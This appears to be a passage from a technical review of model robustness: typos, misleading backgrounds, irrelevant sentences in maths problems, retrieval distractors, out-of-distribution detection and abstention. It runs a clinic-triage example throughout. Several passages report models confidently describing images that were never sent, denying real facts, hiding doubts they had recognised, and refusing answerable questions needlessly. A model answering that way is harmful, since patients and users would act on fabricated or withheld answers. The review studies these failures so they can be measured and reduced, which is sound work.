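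Typos did by far the most damage, though the effect varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started more than 9 points behind, at 62.4%, but lost only 1.3 and finished about a point ahead. The test used one random set of typos and 500 requests, so that one-point difference means nothing, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct's loss of its lead is probably real. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost 25.9 points. Part of that loss may be an artefact, because each model could write only 20 tokens, and a smaller version of this model used them all on reasoning before it gave an answer.

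Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Changing the requests to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that lower case is not a problem for this task, but a more likely explanation is that the requests were already in lower case, since even a harmless edit usually changes an answer or two among thousands. Testers should count how many inputs an edit alters before they report that a system withstands it.

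The newest models in this group of studies are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven of them, from Laya-421M to Clef-27B. Five are based on Qwen3.5. Typos in 20% of the longer content words lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points, while removing capitals and punctuation changed it by at most 4 points. Delaunay's software never altered words such as "not" and "without", so that the expected response would stay correct. The test therefore leaves out some of the typos most likely to cause harm, such as one that changes "no chest pain" to "now chest pain" at a clinic.

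Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) added typos, extra spaces and uncertain or dramatic wording to messages from patients, then asked language models, including GPT-4, what the patients should do. The changes made the models more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. Errors in that direction are the dangerous ones for the clinic, so it should report separately how many messages move to a lower urgency and how many move to a higher one.

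### Synthetic noise and noise recorded in use

Because synthetic noise has a known type and strength, Shah and colleagues could trace Canary's weakness to echo, room acoustics and changes in speed and pitch. They could not have done this with ordinary recordings such as those in Common Voice, a collection of speech that volunteers record themselves. Common Voice mixes cheap microphones, background sounds and unfamiliar pronunciation, so a poor score on it does not show which of these caused the errors.

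Synthetic noise lacks many features of real noise. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that adds fog to a flat photograph has no information about distance. People raise their voices in a noisy street, and adding traffic noise to a studio recording doesn't reproduce that change. Phones correct typing mistakes, sometimes into the wrong word, so a real message about chest pain may contain "chess pain", while a typo program would produce "chset pain".

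Real inputs can also have several problems at once. A photograph from a moving car at dusk may be dark, blurred and compressed, while ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light compression used to save every file. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B with pairs of edits, and its MMLU score dropped by up to about 45%, far more than with any single edit. The order of the edits also changed the result.

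Data recorded in use contain these combinations, but scores on different datasets are hard to compare. Ganesh and colleagues' tests included real customer messages to an Indian fantasy-cricket company. The best model classified 53.7% of them correctly, while 32 of the 41 models scored above 80% on SNIPS, an older set of smart-home commands. Untidy writing may explain part of the gap, but the cricket messages have 53 possible labels and SNIPS has seven, so the comparison can't show how much.

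Many tests combine the two approaches. Shah and colleagues mixed real background sounds into clean speech, so the sounds were realistic and their strength was known. For accents, they used real speakers and excluded poor recordings, but they compared the results with those for audiobooks read by other people, so their accent scores also reflect differences in what the speakers said.

The clinic could do better with text. A receptionist could take 500 real messages and correct the spelling without changing anything else. The clinic would then have a clean and a noisy version of each message, with errors that patients actually made. This would take a few hours, and a nurse should check any words the receptionist had to guess.

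## Familiar things in unfamiliar contexts, and irrelevant information

Even clear inputs can cause failures when they are out of context. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. A classifier that used only the ground would get 95% of these photographs right, and about 95% of held-out ones.

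To find out whether the classifier relies on the animal or the ground, the developer has to vary them independently. If half of each animal's test photographs show grass and half show sand, a classifier that uses only the ground will score 50%, while one that uses the animal will score as well as before. The correct answer stays the same when only the ground changes, so this is a metamorphic relation. Most real classifiers probably use a mixture of cues, so their scores will fall, but not all the way to 50%.

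### Animals, elephants and teapots

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a natural version of this test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from the same places on other days and from nine new places in the region.

| Input | Errors at familiar places | Errors at new places |
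|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Errors more than doubled in both cases. Cropping cut the gap from 22 points to 11, which suggests that the background caused a good part of it, although cropping also makes the animal larger in the frame. The remaining gap may come from lighting, camera type and viewing angle. These changed along with the background, so the test, though realistic, can't isolate one cause.

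Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, had finer control because they edited their pictures. They pasted an elephant at many positions in a photograph of a living room and ran an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. The detector missed the elephant in some positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also sometimes stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room.

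Most of the changes in detection seem to have happened because the pasted object covered part of the original objects. Across 29 images, using a fairly loose standard for matching boxes, a pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. Where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%. Pasting also creates abrupt edges that real photographs lack. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar errors when they copied an object to another spot in its own photograph, so unfamiliar combinations of objects can't fully explain the errors.

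Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for the editing. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as birds and vehicles, and pasted each one onto a background from another image of the same class and, separately, onto a background from a random class. Both versions have cut marks, so the difference between them measures the effect of a misleading background. ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the originals, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. A tester who compared only the originals with the random-background versions would put the effect of the misleading background at 20 points instead of 6. For the other ImageNet-trained networks, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 8 to 14 points.

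Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, still classified 40% to 50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Relying on the background can help when the object is blurred, and people use context too. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, it became much better at handling mismatches between object and background but less accurate on ordinary photographs. A developer therefore has to estimate how often the system will encounter objects in unusual settings, such as a cow on a beach, before deciding whether to accept that loss of accuracy.

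For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to take unedited photographs of household objects in their own homes, telling them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They kept 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object. Networks trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on these photographs than on ImageNet's photographs of the same kinds of object. ResNet-152 named 29% correctly, while people named about 95% correctly in a preliminary test. Barbu and colleagues had assigned the conditions at random, so they could measure how much each one affected accuracy. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst settings was about 15% for background, 15% for viewpoint and 20% for rotation.

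All four studies tested networks that are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The problem persists, however. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how unrelated an object is to its scene. Its controls present the objects alone on black, white or noisy backgrounds to test whether a model can recognise them without a scene.

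Many current systems also receive several images at once, some of them irrelevant. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested three vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One irrelevant picture lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and five lowered it by 13.3. The models often picked out the right picture but still gave the wrong answer, which accounted for about 10 of the 13.3 points. Deleting the other pictures after a correct choice restored accuracy completely. These models are small, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

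### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

The equivalent test for language adds a sentence to a problem without changing the answer. For example, the original problem might be, "A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?"

| Added sentence | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 72 − 50 = 22 |
| "The baker's sister made 9 loaves last week." | 22 |
| "Eight of the rolls came out slightly burnt." | 22, or 14 if the reader assumes the baker threw them away |

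A model that answers 31 after reading about the sister has clearly made a mistake by adding her loaves to the rolls, but the case of the burnt rolls is less clear.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built their test set, GSM-IC, from 100 school mathematics problems. They made each test problem by adding one sentence, generated from a template, to one of these. The templates varied whether the sentence was on the same topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to the people in the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the others. They checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer. The full set has 58,052 problems, and they used a sample of 4,000.

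Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems when prompted to work step by step. When an irrelevant sentence was added, it solved 72.4%. It solved every version of only 6 of the 100 original problems, though this is a very strict measure because each problem had about 40 versions. Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones (to 80.7%). Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%.

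The drop from 95% may overstate the effect of distraction. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the same model solved only about 60% of a wider set. The model probably solved some of the chosen problems by luck, and any change to the wording could have made it fail them. Rewording the same problems without adding a distraction would have shown how much of the 95% was luck.

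In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote word problems containing details that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known "NoOp" problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count towards the total. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

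When math problems included irrelevant information, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and without the irrelevant information, generally didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

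### Is the added sentence really irrelevant?

People usually mention things for a reason, so a model may sensibly assume that a detail matters. Some of the NoOp problems are worded in a way that encourages this assumption. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" as an instruction to use it. In another, a shopper asks what to pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The mistake o1-preview made there is much harder to excuse, because it calculated last year's bill.

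*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to measure how much of the drop came from ambiguity. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new distractors, 945 of which were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was truly irrelevant and kept only 117. On the unfiltered set, the drop was close to the original one. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the same version that had lost 32 points in the original study, so the difference seems to come from the choice of questions more than from any progress in the models.

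This is good evidence against the strongest reading of the 2024 result, but the filter has a problem. The sentences a language model calls ambiguous may be the same ones that lead language models into errors, in which case the filter removes the hard cases along with the faulty ones. For example, it rejected "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which a careful person would ignore when asked about this season. Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the distractors, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. The models' losses were also negligible with the distractors Opus kept, which makes the problem somewhat less serious. People who had not seen the original problems would be better judges than either model.

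Test designers can also avoid disputes about whether added information is irrelevant by building problems in which its irrelevance can be proved. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate each problem from a graph of the reasoning steps and insert distractors at known points. They still found that models were significantly sensitive to the distractors, both in choosing the steps and in doing the arithmetic.

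*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reported a more reassuring result with newer models. It gave open-weight models a four-step logical deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most models handled 32 extra rules, and two, phi-4-reasoning-plus and qwen3.5-9b, made no errors even with 128. However, deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% with 64. Logical rules state exactly what follows from what, so they give a model less reason to infer the writer's intention than a remark about small kiwis does.

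A supposedly irrelevant sentence can even help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and the model's most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model switched to "Spanish". The added sentence contained no fact about Argentina, but it made clear what kind of answer the writer wanted.

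### Reasoning models

As with typos, the evidence on whether step-by-step reasoning helps with distractors is mixed. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla. Standard models lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 and wrote about five times as much text.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. Models with no reasoning mode lost an estimated 2.6 points more than models that reason by default, with a standard error of 3 points. This is compatible with no benefit from reasoning, but also with a benefit of 8 points, so it is too weak to establish the paper's conclusion that reasoning gives no protection.

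Reasoning may sometimes make distraction worse. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned distracting objects more often than the models they were built from, and that the difference was consistent among wrong answers. This may be partly because reasoning models write more and so have more chances to mention everything in the picture.

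### Long documents and retrieved text

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model along with the user's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and the search usually returns some passages that don't help. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distractor to 11 existing benchmarks: a random document, a random earlier conversation, and a synthetic passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The scores are averages over the 11 benchmarks:

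| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |

Look-alike passages lowered the scores of all four models the most, and with these passages added, gpt-oss-120b scored higher than Gemini-2.5-Pro. The size of the drop varied by test. Gemini fell from 87.3% to 37.4% on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. These models date from 2025, and their developers' newer models may do better.

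The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, depends heavily on Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest scores. The 80% drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score on one tool-use benchmark fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, its overall loss would be about 45%, and Gemini's would be 29% instead of 38%. Lee and colleagues also filtered out distractors that might help a model, which removed 2.7% of the data. But a passage that gives no help can still make a question ambiguous, so some of the look-alikes may have the same fault as the burnt rolls.

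Longer inputs tend to lower accuracy, but this may be mainly because they usually contain more passages that compete with the right one. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separates the two effects and finds that competing passages cause most of the loss that grows with length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) finds that a small share of hard distractors causes most of the drop in accuracy, and that adding more changes little. Filtering them out also recovers little in most cases, because the few that remain are enough to mislead the model. *MUDDLE* (2026) makes this distinction by testing documents on the same topic separately from random ones.

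The largest drops in accuracy can again come from questions with no clear answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) hid a numeric code in a text and asked a model to find it. Decoys with a different label, such as "backup code", left accuracy at 100%. Decoys identical to the true sentence except for the number cut it almost to zero. A reader who finds two sentences giving different numbers for the same code can't tell which is right. With one such decoy, accuracy fell by about a third, and with two, by about two thirds. Guessing among the matching sentences would give 50% and 33%, so the model did about as well as anyone could expect. A better test would expect the model to report the conflict.

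Training models on irrelevant information can help them ignore it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding documents without the answer cut the language model's score on factual questions by 30–40%. After the developers trained it on questions paired with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%. They ran this test on their own benchmark, and training on one kind of irrelevant information may not protect against others.

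The clinic would face this problem if its software passed a patient's earlier messages to the classifier along with the new one. The clinic could test each new message alone, with an unrelated conversation, and with an equally long conversation about similar symptoms. Comparing the results for the two conversations would separate the effect of competing content from the effect of length. As with family history, the nurses would have to label each new message together with the earlier ones.

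## Inputs the system should not answer

Unlike prompts with distractors, some inputs have no correct answer, or none that the system is in a position to give. The system should decline to answer these, and testers have to check both that it declines and that it does so in a useful way.

### Sorting the cases

Suppose the clinic adds a chatbot that replies to patients' questions, alongside the classifier that sorts messages by urgency. Seven kinds of input should make one or the other abstain:

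| Case | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown category | A supplier's invoice arrives through the message form | Give no urgency label and pass it to reception |
| Missing input | "What is this rash?" with no photograph attached | Point out that no photograph arrived and ask for one |
| Corrupt file | The photograph opens as grey blocks | Report that the file is unreadable and ask for another copy |
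| False premise | "When should I take the antibiotics you prescribed?" from a patient who has no prescription | Correct the patient if the records are clear, otherwise pass to a person |
| Underspecified question | "Can I double the dose?" | Ask which medicine the patient means |
| Unanswerable question | "Will my migraines be gone by June?" | Explain that nobody can know this |
| Request outside the system's purpose | "Can you check my tenancy agreement?" | Decline and suggest where to get help |

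A plain "I don't know" would be safe in most of these cases but rarely helpful. A patient can add a missing photograph in ten seconds if the chatbot points out that it's missing. The chatbot also has to judge how urgent a message is, even when it can't answer the question. A patient who writes "What is this rash? My lips are swelling" needs a nurse immediately, even if they forgot to attach the photograph.

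A system can correct a false premise only if it knows the premise is false. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *DeclineCraft* with questions about the video game Minecraft, including some about features that the game's wiki documented only after the models' reference documents ended. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and so would give 0 points. The item does exist and gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for the claim. A clinic's chatbot could similarly deny the existence of a medicine that came out last month.

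Public benchmarks are least useful for testing requests outside a system's purpose, because each system's purpose is different. *EARS* (2026) warns that artificially altered requests may not reflect what users ask or the limits of a particular system. The clinic's receptionists could probably list fifty real out-of-scope requests in an afternoon.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's probabilities add up to 100% across the labels it knows, so an invoice has to land somewhere among urgent, same-day and routine. Out-of-distribution detection adds a check in three steps:

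1. Compute a score for each input, which should be higher the less the input resembles the training data.
2. Set a threshold.
3. Reject inputs that score at or above the threshold, and let the classifier label the rest.

The field got its name and its simplest score from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They used the probability of the classifier's favourite label. Written so that a higher value means a less familiar input, the score is

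$S(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$

If the classifier assigns probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% to the invoice, the invoice scores 0.55. A repeat prescription that the classifier labels routine with 97% probability scores 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would reject the invoice and accept the prescription.

The score can work even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But its probabilities for real digits were usually even higher, so the score still separated real digits from noise fairly well.

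Researchers mostly report two measures of a detector. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers.

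Suppose the clinic tries a detector on 20 outliers and 100 ordinary messages:

| Score | Outliers | Ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 60 |

There are 2,000 ways to pair an outlier with an ordinary message. Each outlier at 0.7 beats 95 ordinary messages and ties with five, which counts as 97.5 wins. The four rows total 1,772.5 wins, so the AUROC is about 89%. To catch 19 of the 20 outliers, the clinic has to set the threshold at 0.3, which also rejects 40 of the 100 ordinary messages, a false-positive rate of 40%.

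Even with an AUROC of 89%, the system would reject two in five ordinary messages, and reception would have to read them. If only 1% of real messages are outliers, about 98% of the rejected messages would be ordinary.

The second measure also depends on which group counts as positive, so a figure is hard to interpret without its definition. Many papers treat ordinary inputs as the positives, so they report the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. In this example, that share would be 55%.

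### How the choice of outliers changes the result

A developer has to test a detector on some particular set of outliers, and the choice matters a great deal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods on "near" outliers, which are hard to distinguish from the known classes, and "far" ones, which are easier. For a classifier of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10), photographs of other objects are near, while digits and textures are far. These are the AUROC scores of three methods:

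| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest label probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN (distance to similar training images) | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH (trims the network's internal activity) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH did best of the three on ImageNet but was almost 13 points worse than the 2016 baseline on CIFAR-10's near outliers, and no method did best on every test. A developer could truthfully report either 96% or 78% for ASH on ImageNet, depending on whether the outliers were far or near. Part of that gap arises because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet outlier sets into near and far by how well detectors did on them.

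Outlier sets also need cleaning. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one set because they overlapped with the known classes. A detector that correctly accepted those images would have been penalized. Training a detector on example outliers helped mainly when the test outliers resembled those examples.

Detectors can also undo a classifier's robustness to noise. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the ordinary inputs, most detection methods lost more than 10 points of AUROC on ImageNet's near outliers. Many detectors treat a blurry picture of a dog as something new, even though dogs are a known class. The clinic should therefore run its typo tests with the detector switched on, in case the detector treats "chset pain" as unfamiliar and sends the message to reception.

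### Questions that language models should not answer

A chatbot can reply with any text, so it doesn't need a separate label for "none of these". The tester has to judge whether a reply counts as abstaining.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. It sorts the reasons for abstaining into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question from ordinary maths and science problems. The baker's problem would become just "How many rolls are left?"

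A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The main score was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. The judge's prompt, reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), includes the label for whether the model should have abstained. This could easily bias a small model's judgments, so testers who reuse the prompt should remove the label.

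Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of famously unknown facts to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average, but a system prompt that described when to abstain helped.

These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 2026 and found no significant link between how often a model correctly abstained and its size or release date. Giving a model five passages from the game's wiki significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the model search up to twice more then lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. Additional loosely related text may make a model overconfident, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

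Models also still struggle with questions that contain false premises. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models on quantum computing, including questions that wrongly assumed an algorithm could solve a whole class of hard problems. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4% on ordinary open-ended questions and 64.9% on those with false premises. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.7% and 65.7%. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may be due to one set being harder than the other.

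#### What reasoning training does

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the decline also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. Letting one model reason for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which got worse on some datasets. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

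*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across six model families, which is stronger evidence than two pairs of models. Reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in their non-reasoning counterparts. They also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study, although the people had the easier task of only choosing between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable". The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but then kept reasoning.

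The cause seems to be what training rewards, more than reasoning itself. When Tsvilodub and colleagues trained small reasoning models to stop once they had worked out whether information was missing, abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning became 44% shorter. The models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions.

However, the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may partly have learned to recognise the benchmarks' style. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found a similar shortcut in models trained to abstain on questions about a robot's surroundings. The models gave the same response to a question whatever scene they saw, and simple classifiers that read only the question did just as well. Certain words, such as "who", signalled that a question was unanswerable. Thakur and colleagues guarded against this by removing questions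 with words like "new" and "recently", and by choosing a question-writing model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hard to tell apart.

The effect of reasoning also depends on the definition of abstention. Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 13 models that had no documents to consult. Reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise, and the finding changed when the team counted these denials as abstentions. The right definition depends on the application. The denial "No such medicine exists" helps a patient who misspelled a name, but it could lead another to stop taking a new drug.

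### Images that were never sent

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any pictures. More than 60% of the time on average, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the nonexistent images without expressing doubt. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

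Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, without attaching any images. It diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer. The prompts for this experiment falsely stated that there was one attachment, which probably made the problem worse. However, a model might receive roughly the same input if a clinic's software recorded an upload and then lost the file.

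The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through their APIs. A clinic that tried its questions in a chat app would therefore overestimate how often the models notice a missing image through an API.

The same experiment raises doubts about ordinary image benchmarks. Without the images, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. Some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, because many of the questions are multiple-choice or yes/no. Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed 77% of a microscopy benchmark. Its questions have up to five options, and three models guessing at random among five would remove about 49%. The actual share is much higher, but it still overstates how many questions the models can answer from the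 text without guessing.

This test is easy for a developer to run. The clinic can send each question with the right photograph, with no photograph, and with a damaged file. Ordinary software should catch the last two cases before they reach the model, since checking that a file exists and opens doesn't require AI. The clinic should still test the model directly in case that check fails.

### Wrong answers and needless refusals

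A chatbot that replies "Please call the clinic" to everything would have perfect recall on unanswerable questions. The test suite therefore needs answerable questions too, preferably ones that closely resemble the unanswerable ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with both kinds. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises and needlessly refused 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

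Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 263 pairs of tasks in *AgentAbstain*. In each pair, one task was fine and the other had a single flaw, such as a missing detail, that should have made the agent stop. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing a problem with the rebooking, so testers need to check the order of an agent's actions as well as its final message.

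A system that reports its confidence can trade wrong answers against refusals. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives a risk-coverage curve. Take the 1,000 messages with typos, 120 of which the clinic's classifier got wrong, and suppose it passes the least certain ones to reception:

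| Coverage | Wrong labels | Risk | Passed to reception | Of these, the classifier had right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 63 | 7% | 100 | 43 |
| 70% | 21 | 3% | 300 | 201 |
| 50% | 5 | 1% | 500 | 385 |

The first 100 handovers prevent 57 errors, while the last 200 prevent only 16. If the classifier's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, risk would stay at 12% at every level of coverage, and handing over messages would only reduce the number it answers. Two systems can be compared only at the same coverage or over the whole risk-coverage curve.

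Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, illustrate why. They gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, with an option to abstain. Each question had one version with the right answer among the options and one without it. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Wilcox and colleagues call these false abstentions, which seems too harsh, because a model that doesn't know the answer ought to abstain. Their published rates imply roughly the following results for three of the models when the right answer was available:

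| Model | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 37% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% | 30% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | almost 100% | 42% |

Astra abstained the most and was rarely wrong when it answered. Sol gave more right answers in total, but also far more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

A system that often abstains may still fail to notice when the right answer is missing. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the right answer with another wrong option, abstention rose by only 5 points on average. Astra chose a wrong option about 3% of the time when the right one was present and about 26% when it was absent. No experts checked the questions, so some of these apparent errors may be faults in the test.

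### The case for a reject option, and its limits

A reject option gives a system a way to hand over an input instead of forcing an answer. The main argument for building one in is that some handovers are much cheaper than the errors they prevent. If a handover costs $h$, a wrong label costs $w$, and the classifier is right with probability $p$, it should answer only when

$(1 - p)w < h, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \dfrac{h}{w}$

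If an error is 50 times as bad as a handover, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly treats the threshold as the value of the fallback. A handover is worth less at 2 a.m. if nobody is at reception, so the clinic may need a different fallback at night.

The rule requires a trustworthy $p$. Agents' stated confidence now matches their average accuracy better, but according to the *Key Findings* of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their ability to predict which tasks they will fail has stagnated. Confidence in an answer is also the wrong signal for some inputs. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that detecting unanswerable questions takes a different signal from detecting wrong answers. For example, a chatbot can give a high-confidence answer about when to take antibiotics without detecting that the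 patient has none. The clinic would probably need to check both whether the question is answerable and whether the answer is likely to be right, with a separate threshold and tests for each.

The argument against relying on detection is that every detector must accept most ordinary inputs, so it will also accept any new input that looks like one. Some problems leave no trace in the text, such as when dictation software drops a "no" or the web form delivers a message days late. No score computed from the text alone could reliably catch either case, however high its AUROC. The clinic could catch the late message by checking its timestamp, but only if someone had anticipated that failure.

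A reject option is still worth having because it catches many inputs that would otherwise get a wrong answer. But the clinic shouldn't treat acceptance by the detector as evidence that a message is safe to process automatically. It would need other safeguards, such as having a nurse read a random sample of accepted messages each day.

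## Tool failures and changed surroundings for agents and robots

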